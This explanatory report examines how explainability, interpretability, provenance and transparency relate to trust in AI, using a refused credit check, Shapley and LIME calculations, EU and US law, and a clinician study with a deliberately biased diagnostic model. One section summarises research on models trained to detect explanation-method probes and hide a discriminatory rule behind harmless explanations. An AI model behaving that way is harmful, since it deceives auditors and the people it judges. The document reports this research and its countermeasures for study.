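# Explainability, interpretability, provenance and transparency as routes to trust in AI systems

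## What the four terms mean and what trust requires

Explainability, interpretability, provenance and transparency are properties that developers, regulators and standards bodies ask of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, largely because they expect these properties to give people better grounds for trust. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) dates the demand to the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning in symbols and rules. Their builders wanted explanations for testing the programs and for persuading people to rely on them, and they could produce a trace of the reasoning fairly easily. However, developers often struggled to read the traces, and users mostly could not follow them. A modern neural network offers no such trace; it learns from data, and its working parts are numbers, a trillion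 or more in some systems.

Explainability is the ability to tell a person how a system reached an output. The explanation often comes afterwards, from a separate method that probes the system. Interpretability is how well a person can understand the model's own workings, either because its builders kept it simple or because researchers have since analysed its internals. Provenance is a record of where data, a model or a piece of content came from and how it changed. Transparency is how much information about a system, its outputs and its maker is available to the people concerned. The rest of this report uses the terms this way, roughly as machine-learning researchers do.

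A declined loan application shows how much the four terms differ. Suppose a bank's model scores the application, the bank declines it, and the applicant has no training in statistics or software.

| Evidence | What the applicant would receive | Question it answers | What it leaves unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | A letter saying that existing debt counted most against her | Why did I get this result? | Whether the letter describes what the model did; whether the result was right |
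| Interpretability | The scorecard itself, with the points for each answer and the pass mark | How does the model score anyone? | Whether the points are sensible or fair |
| Provenance | A record of which credit bureau supplied the debt figure and when, and which past loans the model learned from | Where did the information come from? | Whether the figure is correct; how much it mattered |
| Transparency | A notice that software scored the application, who built it, how often it errs and where to complain | What is this system, and who answers for it? | Why this application failed |

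She cannot learn from any row whether the refusal was right, meaning that she would have failed to repay. The bank seldom learns that either, since a person refused a loan gets no chance to repay it. But she can use two rows together to find one kind of error. If the letter gives her debts as the reason and the record shows the figure that the bureau supplied, she can compare that figure with what she owes, which she knows better than anyone at the bank.

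### Rival definitions

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the terms differently. It treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct characteristics that support one another. Transparency can show people "what happened" in the system. Explainability concerns the system's mechanisms and can show "how" it made a decision. Interpretability can show "why" it made that decision and what the decision means to the user, given the system's purpose.

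Machine-learning researchers more often use interpretability to describe the model. In *Tracing the Data Trail*, Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) define interpretability as a passive property, the extent to which people can directly understand a model's internals, and reserve explainability for active processes that produce reasons a person can follow. Practitioners lean the same way. In the interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 participants tied explainability to a model's output and 10 of 15 tied interpretability to the model itself. The same study's literature review found that some papers treat the words as synonyms and others separate them, but those that separate them don't agree on what each word means.

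In the loan example, the two terms nearly swap meanings between machine-learning research and NIST. A machine-learning researcher would class the bank's letter as explainability, because someone has added an account to a model's output. But NIST recommends addressing risks to *interpretability* by describing why a system made a particular prediction, as the letter does. The researcher would call the scorecard interpretable, yet it fits fairly well with NIST's definition of explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation. A company that promises "interpretability" could therefore provide either document and claim to have kept its promise.

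NIST had used the words differently two years earlier. In its draft *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021), explainability refers to the user's *perception* of how a model works, such as what output to expect for a given input. Interpretability fills a "meaning deficit" by helping the user tell whether the model is doing its intended job and what its output implies for their own decisions. Transparency fills an "information deficit", and the draft lists it both among the ways people perceive a system and among guiding principles such as fairness. In the first draft of its framework, NIST sorted its characteristics into technical, socio-technical and guiding-principle classes. By August 2022, it had replaced those classes with seven interrelated elements of equal rank, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NIST Releases Second Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) reported. The final text of 2023 raised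 one element above the rest, and NIST is now revising the framework again.

In a technical specification issued in September 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopt explainability as the umbrella term (ISO/IEC, 2025). They define it as a property that enables a given human audience to understand the reasons for a system's behaviour. An ISO/IEC draft from March 2025, which gives fuller definitions, distinguishes two things that an explanation may express. A *rationale* identifies causes that affected the decision, while a *justification* identifies sufficient grounds for the decision without assuming that the system used them. Both count as explanations under this definition, so the bank's letter could be a proper explanation even if it bore no relation to how the model scored the applicant.

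Such a letter would lack what researchers call faithfulness. A faithful explanation describes what the model did rather than merely sounding plausible. The broader definitions deliberately do not require this. *GFGE* (2026), a paper proposing a common framework for explanation methods, distinguishes the interpretability of a model, the explainability of a result, and the interpretability of an explanation, which is whether the recipient understands it. It adds that these are capacities and guarantee neither fidelity nor any benefit to the user.

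Other definitions differ in audience or goal. The glossary of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines an interpretable model as one that developers and domain experts can directly understand. Explanation aims to make decisions understandable to end users to build trust, often through a second, approximate model. Experts therefore understand the model itself, while end users often get an approximation, which may be realistic but is a large assumption to build into a definition. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) treats explainability as the second and harder of two steps for physicists, who first identify a component or behaviour of the model and then relate it to known physical principles or causes.

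Provenance and transparency are less disputed, though their scope also varies. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a report for the Mozilla Foundation, treats transparency as a broader term that includes explainability and data provenance, as well as the system's purpose, its metrics and who is responsible for it. Hohensinner and colleagues instead describe provenance and transparency as depending on each other. Nobody can trace data through an opaque system, and openness about a finished language model does not reveal its sources, because training turns text into numerical parameters that do not link back to the originals. Someone therefore has to record the sources outside the model from the start.

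NIST and the ISO/IEC draft also differ on what transparency requires of the discloser. NIST requires only that information be *available* to the people interacting with a system. The ISO/IEC draft requires somebody to *communicate* appropriate information to the relevant stakeholders, and it warns that some disclosures can breach security, privacy or confidentiality. A long technical document on a company's website could meet NIST's wording as soon as it is published, but whether it meets the ISO/IEC draft's wording depends on who reads it.

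### The layered argument

Technologists usually present the four as layers of a single case for trust, and seldom offer any one of them as sufficient. In the figure that accompanies NIST's 2023 text, validity and reliability form the base, because a system must first do its job consistently. Safety, security, explainability with interpretability, privacy and fairness rest on that base. Accountability and transparency stand in a vertical box beside them all because they relate to every other characteristic. According to the text, accountability presupposes transparency, and records of where training data came from can assist with both. Explanation and interpretation help the people who operate, oversee or use the system to understand its purposes and likely effects. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a guide for people who build AI products, links explanation to trust more directly. It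 opens by calling explanations of AI output to users "critical for building trust".

Preece and colleagues proposed building three layers into each explanation. Their example is a system that recognises wildlife in photographs. The bottom layer, traceability, maps the image regions that led to the label "gorilla". The middle layer, justification, names those regions in terms a person recognises, to show that the system was right for the right reasons. The top layer, assurance, adds images of humans that the system did not label as gorillas, to address a failure the public would care about. A developer can stop at the bottom layer, while a member of the public starts at the top. The links between layers are supposed to keep the public version consistent with what the model did.

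All this rests on the assumption, stated by NIST, that people perceive negative risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output or put it in context. NIST's 2021 draft likewise attributed perceived risk to something the person looking at the system lacked: technical background for explainability, information for transparency, and an understanding of outputs for interpretability.

That will sometimes be true, and it is convenient for builders to believe, but it fails in the cases that matter most. If the loan model is bad, an applicant who comes to understand it better ought to perceive more risk. NIST's remark that transparency increases confidence by promoting understanding can hold only where what people learn is reassuring. In the same part of the text, NIST warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, and elsewhere it lists "inaccurate but secure,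 privacy-enhanced, and transparent systems" among the undesirable kinds. It makes a more modest case for openness, which is that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system has the other qualities, and to keep determining this as the system changes. This is a good argument for letting somebody look inside, but it leaves open whether the applicant can do so.

*Trust in AI* (2022) claims in its subtitle that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while interaction with the black box is both. It recommends that people learn how a model behaves instead of trying to understand how it works, and that developers produce "behavior certificates", which give correct, relevant and understandable evidence about the model's behavior. People trust many machines on this basis, and a loan model's error rate is easier to understand than the model itself. But a loan applicant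 then has to judge the test behind the certificate instead of the model, including whether the test covered people like her.

### What trust requires

Trust matters when someone depends on a thing she cannot fully check. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on people who work with automated machinery, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will further a person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Either can occur without the other, since an operator may trust a tool but have no time to switch it on, and a loan applicant may have to rely on a model she does not trust because every lender uses one.

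Lee and See describe good trust as calibrated, meaning that its level matches what the machine can do. Too much trust leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Too little trust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also say that trust has poor *resolution* when large differences in a machine's ability produce only small differences in trust, and high *specificity* when it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole system.

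They also sort the information that supports trust by what it is about: *performance* (what the automation does), *process* (how it operates) and *purpose* (why its designers built it). Test results are evidence of performance, explanations and interpretable models are evidence of process, and disclosures about a maker's intentions are relevant to purpose. Trust tends to be sturdier when it rests on several of these bases instead of one. This finding seems to favour the layered argument only where the trust is deserved, since the ship ran aground because of sturdy trust in a faulty navigation system.

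The philosopher Onora O'Neill has made this point about institutions for decades. Her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* complains that public debate dwells on who is trusted and neglects who deserves it. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said that doctors generally tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. Such polls measure attitudes toward types of people, who may deserve more or less trust than they get. Investors gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while some parents refused a measles vaccine that was safer than the disease. For O'Neill, the practical aim is to trust the trustworthy and refuse the rest, claim by claim, rather than merely to raise trust. This is hard because the untrustworthy have to hide that they are untrustworthy.

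Her lecture also describes a problem that disclosures about AI could easily share. Doctors must give patients consent forms that many cannot understand, so the signature protects the doctor from liability while the patient learns little. Anyone can read school league tables, but only because they rely on simplifications, such as treating exam marks in every subject as equivalent. Evidence for non-experts thus tends to be either unreadable or oversimplified. O'Neill notes that polls reported declining trust over the same decades in which accountability grew stricter, but she allows that malpractice and incompetence caused some of the decline. The correlation alone is weak evidence. The consent form is a stronger argument, because the procedure works as designed and still gives the patient nothing to judge by.

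Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, make the distinction measurable. They call what a person trusts a model to do the contract, and insist on making it explicit, since someone may trust a model to be accurate but distrust it to treat groups equally. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, and a person's trust is *warranted* if that capability causes the trust. A polished interface, for example, can increase a user's trust without improving the model's predictions, and trust gained that way is unwarranted even when the model is good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also holds that trust can be appropriate, in that it fits the system, without being warranted.

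The causal definition lets researchers test how much of people's trust in a model is warranted. They measure trust, change the model's real quality by handicapping it or replacing it with something that is always right, and then measure trust again. A larger change in trust indicates that more of it was warranted. Asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure this, because they have nothing to lose. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust.

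What evidence has to do follows from these accounts taken together. If trust is to rise and fall with a system's reliability, and to do so because of it, the evidence must tend to look different when the system is right and when it is wrong, and the person must be able to see the difference. Bayes' rule puts the first half exactly:

odds that the output is right, given the evidence = odds before × (chance of that evidence if right ÷ chance of it if wrong)

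Suppose a model is right 80 times in 100 and gives a fluent explanation with every output. The explanation is equally likely to accompany right and wrong outputs, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that an output is right stay at 4 to 1, however reassuring people find the explanation. Now suppose the system shows a warning in 60% of the cases where it is wrong and 10% of those where it is right. Of 100 outputs, 20 carry the warning, and 8 of those (40%) are right. Of the 80 without it, 72 (90%) are right. Users who notice the warning can tell which outputs deserve more trust, even though the model is no more accurate than before.

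Jacovi and colleagues give a more extreme case, a model that is right only half the time overall. If an explanation reveals that its correct answers are mostly for one kind of applicant, people can still rely on it for those applicants and ignore it for others. Evidence can also be useful when it produces distrust, and a theory that counts only gains in confidence as success would leave this out.

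The test in each case is whether the evidence helps the person trust the system when it is right and distrust it when it is wrong. What counts as "right" depends on the contract. A diagnostic model is right if its diagnosis is correct, a photograph if it is what the person posting it presents it as, and a company's safety report if its claims are true.

Whether a model's reasoning leads to trust also depends on the person. Jacovi and colleagues point out that someone gains trust from a model's reasoning only if she understands it and already has some idea of what good reasoning on that task looks like. On a task that takes expert knowledge, a layperson may be able to follow a small decision tree and still have no idea whether to believe it. She can still rely on the model's record, on tests, or on an expert who has examined it. She then has to trust something else, the test or the expert,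 and trusting the expert is a matter of trust between people.

### Who has to decide

A non-technical stakeholder is anyone who uses an AI system, is subject to its judgments or must answer for it, without the training to inspect it. Preece and colleagues separate, among others, people who act on a system's output, people whom the resulting decision affects, and people whose data trained it. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky add the wider public and the watchdogs that act on its behalf. Their decisions differ a good deal:

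- A refused customer or a welfare claimant decides whether to accept a result, correct a mistake or contest it, with whatever right to reasons the law gives. Few of them chose the system, so declining to use it is rarely an option.
- A clinician or caseworker decides, one case at a time, whether to follow a recommendation or overrule it.
- A patient decides whether to go along with a professional who has relied on a model that the patient never sees.
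- Someone using a chatbot decides whether to believe an answer, and whether to act on it before checking.
- A viewer of images or a reader of news decides whether an item is what it appears to be and whether to pass it on.
- A manager or elected official decides whether to buy, keep or withdraw a system, and has to defend that choice to the people it affects.
- A citizen decides whether to believe what a company publishes about its own systems, and what to demand of lawmakers.

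A person's role doesn't fully determine what evidence they can use. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to sorting people into experts and laypeople, because a doctor and a patient may both count as "end users" of the same tool but need quite different things from it. They instead describe people by the kind of knowledge they have (formal theory, practical skill with tools or lived experience) and by what it concerns (machine learning, the subject of the data or the surrounding society). The loan applicant knows no machine learning, but she knows her own debts better than anyone. A letter and a data record that draw on that knowledge may pass the test where a fuller technical account of the model would fail.

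Builders have mostly designed explanations for people other than end users and those affected by AI decisions. Suresh and colleagues cite research in which organisations said they wanted explanation tools to give users insight, but only their own developers used them. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky surveyed and interviewed 59 builders with experience of transparency work, whom one would expect to be unusually attentive to the public. Their main concern was accuracy and debugging, ahead of helping end users and affected people understand decisions, and they had little confidence in the available explanation tools.

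## Explaining a refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman in Austria, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit check had rated her financially unable to pay. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had run the check. CK's attempt to find out how the company had reached its result led years later to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), in which the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, recognised a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Legal scholars had argued for almost a decade over whether EU law contained such a right.

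CK relied on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a wholly automated decision significantly affects them. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her this information. She already had a score and a statement that the company had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret relieved it of disclosing anything more.

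In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that she could not tell from this how the score had come about. The ruling became final, but the company sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined to do so in January 2020, according to the referral to Luxembourg by the city's administrative court (Verwaltungsgericht Wien, 2022). The city thought the company had already done enough.

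The Vienna court found clear signs that the information was also wrong. It showed CK to have very good credit standing, while the profile behind the refusal showed the opposite. This mismatch helped her, because she could see that the information did not fit the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent a low score with the same sentence about equal weighting, she would have learned just as little and had no contradiction to point to.

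### What the Court required

An expert appointed by the Vienna court drew up a list of what the company should disclose, which included the data about CK used in the score, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. The company would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. Someone skilled with spreadsheets could then recompute the score and catch a false account, but most phone customers could not.

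The Court of Justice set a different standard, requiring the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard on its own. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex. For a profile like CK's, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the real profile differed from the one she received, the company must explain the difference too.

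The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. Under the ISO/IEC draft's definition, a company could justify a refusal with good reasons that its model never used, but the GDPR doesn't allow this. But the Court did not adopt the Vienna court's suggestion that CK should receive enough information to verify the explanation herself. She has a right to check that the data about her are correct, but she will usually need somebody with more access to find out whether the explanation matches the calculation.

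The Court took the same approach to trade secrets. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. This also applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. A country may not make it a rule to refuse access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria did. This is a reasonable compromise, but it leaves the customer dependent on an official's diligence. In CK's case, the official had accepted an account that the Vienna court thought was contrary to the facts.

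### Dividing a score into shares

To explain a score, companies often use feature attribution, which divides responsibility for the score among the inputs. The best-known version uses Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who contributed to it. In credit scoring, the players are the applicant's traits, and the payoff is the difference between her score and that of a reference applicant.

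In an invented example, the pass mark is 550, the reference applicant scores 600 and the woman applying scores 510. She has three traits that he lacks: arrears on a past bill (A), a short credit history (H) and a certain address (D). To divide the 90-point gap among the traits, the company needs the score for every combination of them.

| Traits present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 600 |
| A | 560 |
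| H | 590 |
| D | 600 |
| A and H | 530 |
| A and D | 560 |
| H and D | 570 |
| A, H and D | 510 |

A trait's effect on the score depends on which other traits the applicant already has. A short history lowers the score by 10 points on its own (600 to 590) but by 30 points when added to arrears (560 to 530). Shapley's solution is to start from the reference applicant, add the traits one at a time in every possible order, and average how much each trait lowers the score across those orders.

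| Order of adding | Arrears | Short history | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, H, D | −40 | −30 | −20 |
| A, D, H | −40 | −50 | 0 |
| H, A, D | −60 | −10 | −20 |
| H, D, A | −60 | −10 | −20 |
| D, A, H | −40 | −50 | 0 |
| D, H, A | −60 | −30 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−50** | **−30** | **−10** |

The same rule in symbols, for a trait *i* among *n* traits, is:

share of *i* = sum over every set *S* of the other traits of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ score(*S* with *i*) − score(*S*) ]

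The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the traits in *S* come before *i*. The shares always add up to the whole difference, here −90. A trait that never changes the score gets zero, and two traits with identical effects get equal shares. These properties are useful in a document that should be fair. Three traits have 8 combinations and twenty have more than a million, so the software for real models, most often a package called SHAP, estimates the shares rather than calculating them exactly.

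An average can also differ from the effect on any actual applicant. The address lowers the score by 20 points if the applicant has a short credit history and otherwise has no effect. Its share of −10 is halfway between the two, and an applicant who reads it would not guess that the model penalises the neighbourhood only for people with little credit history.

### What would have changed the answer

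A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. This is close to what the Court suggested for CK. The invented applicant has 510 points and needs 550. She would have scored 570 without the arrears, or 560 without the short history, so either change would have been enough. With a different address, she would have scored only 530.

She would probably draw different conclusions from the two explanations. She is 40 points short. If she reads the shares as points she could win back, she will conclude that clearing the arrears (50) would get her the contract and a longer history (30) would not. The second conclusion is wrong, because removing the short history from her actual case restores 50 points. A short history lowers her score more in combination with arrears and that address than it does on average. The shares correctly divide the gap between her score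 and the reference applicant's, but she wants to know what would happen if one thing about her changed, and they don't show that. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, for reasonably flexible models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at how a model responds to such changes.

The counterfactual also leaves out her address, because changing it would not have reversed the refusal and the letter lists only sufficient changes. Yet the address may be what she most wants to contest, especially if it stands in for ethnicity or income. The list of shares would include it, with a small number beside it.

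Some counterfactuals are also more useful than others. Suppose the company could truthfully tell her either that a longer credit history would have been enough or that having no arrears would have been enough. Building a longer credit history would take her years, but if the arrears are a clerical error, she could have them corrected this week. A company that has to give only one counterfactual can choose which, and it may not know which would help her. Acting on either may still not get her a contract, because the company could change its model or pass mark before she applies again.

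### Disagreement and disguise

Another common method, LIME (short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), makes small changes to the applicant's data, records the new scores, and fits a simple weighted sum to them, giving more weight to the versions most like her. Suppose the weighting is so tight that only the invented applicant's own score and the three versions with one trait removed count. The fit then gives arrears −60, history −50 and address −20. These add up to −130, although she lost only 90 points, because LIME does not require the contributions to add up to the total. If all eight combinations count equally, the fit gives −50, −30 and −10, which happen to be the Shapley values. A setting she will never hear about therefore determines whether her short history looks nearly as serious as her arrears, even though the model and her data are the same in both cases.

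The choice of reference applicant matters just as much. Suppose the company compares her with people her own age, who mostly have short histories too. The reference score is now 590, and the Shapley values are −60 for arrears and −20 for the address. Her short history drops out of the explanation because the reference applicant has one too. A letter giving the top two reasons would now name arrears and address instead of arrears and history, though both versions would be faithful.

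US credit regulators have long accepted this latitude. The official interpretation of their rule on refusals lets a lender pick its reasons by comparing the applicant either with people who narrowly passed or with all applicants. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagreed about which features mattered most for the same prediction. The data scientists they consulted had no principled way to settle these disagreements, so they relied on rules of thumb or the method they liked best.

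A company could go further and build a model that misleads the explanation method. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) shows how. Both methods query the model with altered versions of a real person's data, many of them unrealistic, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The researchers trained a detector to recognise these artificial cases. Their model applied a discriminatory rule to real people and a harmless one to cases the detector flagged. In one test on German credit data, the hidden rule sorted people by gender, but the explanations tended to highlight other factors. The method worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

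Counterfactuals are vulnerable too. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack and three of the same colleagues trained models whose counterfactuals appeared to require equally large changes from different groups. But slightly altering the input of someone in a favoured group revealed a far easier route to approval. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2023), Carmichael and Scheirer developed ways to detect and counter models built to mislead LIME and SHAP. These methods require an auditor to query the model many times, which a refused customer with a single letter cannot do. There is little evidence that lenders manipulate explanations in these ways. A lender that prefers some reasons to others can more easily favour them by choosing the reference group, which the rules allow.

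A company could avoid much of the trouble by using a model simple enough to need no added explanation, as Amsterdam tried to do for screening welfare claims. Attribution is still the usual way to explain complex models, including image models, for which it often produces a heat map.

### Why higher trust ratings prove little

Researchers often test explanations by asking people how much they trust the system. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, did this with a web-based loan approval game. Participants reviewed applications and received recommendations from two models. One model was about 90% accurate, and the other, trained on partly scrambled outcomes, was about 65% accurate. Each participant saw the same kind of explanation for both models, then rated them on a five-point scale.

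| Explanation | Mean trust (1–5) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.98 |
| Feature importance | 3.51 |
| More detailed, with context | 3.87 |
| Interactive, answering the user's queries | 4.22 |

Advocates of interactive explanation would hope for this pattern, but only 15 people took part, three or four for each kind of explanation. Sunny also sorted them by age and familiarity with AI, which left many combinations empty. The paper describes the sample as large enough to detect medium-sized effects, but detecting them across four separate groups would normally take well over a hundred people. It gives the number of applications each person reviewed as 5 in one place and 15 in another. Sunny calls the results exploratory, and they are best read as an example of a common way of measuring trust.

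That way of measuring would be a problem even with a thousand participants. Suppose people give a good model and a bad model a 3 each. After an explanation that helps them tell the two apart, they give the good one a 4 and the bad one a 2. Their trust now matches quality better, but the average is still 3. If an explanation instead raises both ratings to 4, the average rises, but people are no better at telling which model to rely on. Sunny's table gives one average for each kind of explanation across both models, so readers can't tell which of these happened.

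The participants' remarks are more worrying. They accepted even the worse model more readily when they could follow its reasoning or challenge it, and they often equated understandable decisions with fair ones. According to Sunny, experts' trust matched the quality of the models, while novices were the most influenced by whether there was an explanation. On the questionnaire, strongly agreeing with "I can count on it to be correct all the time" counts towards a better score. But anyone who strongly agrees with that about a model that is wrong one time in ten trusts it too much.

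The participants also played the lender's part, whereas CK was the person the decision was about. She needed to find out whether the credit check had treated her correctly, rather than to trust it more.

### Three duties to give reasons

What she can find out depends largely on which law applies. The GDPR, the EU's AI Act and US credit law all require someone to give reasons, but for different decisions and with different consequences.

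| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 | US adverse-action notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Wholly automated ones with legal or similarly significant effects | Those that rest on the output of a high-risk AI system, even if a person decides | Refusals of credit, whether by a person or a machine |
| What the person receives | The procedure and principles applied to her data | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons, and the name of any credit bureau whose report counted |
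| What she can do next | Ask for human review, state her view, contest the decision | Complain to a supervisory authority | Get the report free of charge and dispute errors in it |

Article 22 of the GDPR allows wholly automated decisions of this kind only when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the applicant can demand that a human review it. The explanation under Article 15 is mainly meant to help her use that right. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Having an employee sign off on the score therefore doesn't necessarily avoid the rules, and the duty to explain can fall on the scoring company.

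However, this right requires an actual decision. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has rejected the view that a mere possibility of harm is enough. Someone who worries about her score but has not yet lost anything because of it can ask for her data, but she can't use this right to ask for the logic behind the score.

Courts have not settled how much detail the customer gets. Under the English text of the 2025 judgment, she must be able to understand *which* of her data the company used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds *how* the company used them, but the release is not binding. Two months later a regional court in Bavaria, LG Bayreuth (2025), took the broader view that a credit bureau must explain which data affected the score, how, and how heavily, and that trade secrets do not excuse it from explaining.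 Another Bavarian court dismissed a similar claim. It found no automated decision in the case and also accepted the company's secrecy argument.

According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a court in Wiesbaden sided in November 2025 with a consumer who had lost a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score of 85.96%. The court found SCHUFA's generic explanation inadequate and required the data protection authority to make SCHUFA provide an individual one. Austria's data protection authority had moved faster, writing to the financial services trade association twelve days after the judgment in CK's case to draw its attention to the ruling (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

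Article 86 of the AI Act could help in cases the GDPR does not cover, chiefly when a person makes the decision but relies on an AI system. It applies to the uses listed in Annex III, which include creditworthiness checks, and requires whoever uses the system, in CK's case the phone operator, to provide the explanation. Under the current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so a wholly automated refusal like hers would normally remain a matter for the GDPR. The Act's article on penalties sets fine levels for a list of breaches that does not include Article 86, but member states must have penalties for any infringement.

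It is hard to say whether anyone can use Article 86 yet, though on a literal reading the right already applies. Both artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* and a consumer guide from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave its starting date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The law firm COBALT points out that these uses include credit assessment. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone, and the *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) still shows 2 August 2026 as the general starting date.

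But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed, as FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes. A lender could argue that no credit model has that status before December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists. The lender could also rely on the amended transition rule, under which the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new date only once their design changes significantly. COBALT observes that the amendment does not define such a change. A company that keeps its old scoring model unchanged could stay outside the Act for years. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply.

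**US adverse-action notices.** American law is older and less ambitious, and for an ordinary refusal it may be more useful. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its main reasons in specific terms, or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not say only that she failed to reach the qualifying score. Lenders usually give up to four reasons, such as card balances too high for the credit limit. These requirements apply however complex the model is and whether or not a human took part. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the notice to name the bureau and explain her right to a free copy of the report and to dispute mistakes.

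A lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether it was too long or too short, and need not say how much each reason counted or what would have changed the result. The invented applicant could receive a notice listing arrears, short history and address without learning that one change could have been enough to reverse the refusal. But if she has no arrears, she will recognise the error immediately and know which bureau to write to.

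CK would have gained something different from each law. An American-style notice would have come without a lawsuit and could have shown her any wrong entry in her credit file, but it would not have obliged the operator to reconsider. An explanation under Article 86 would have covered the part the credit check played, which she already knew. The GDPR was slower than the other two by years, and she had to win in court before anyone established what the company owed her, but it is the only one of the three under which she could insist that a person look at the refusal again.

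## Heat maps shown to clinicians with a biased diagnostic model

Unlike a refused phone customer, a clinician who receives an AI system's explanation knows the subject, so she ought to notice if a pneumonia model has relied on a patient's collarbones. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration calls on developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians catch a faulty model by reviewing its explanations.

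The researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two cases came without AI predictions, to establish a baseline. Six came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to also see a heat map with each prediction, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model's prediction. The other 231 saw the predictions alone.

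One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted bones, whose density falls with age, instead of lungs.

| What clinicians saw | Change from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
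| Standard model, no map | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | 63.9% |

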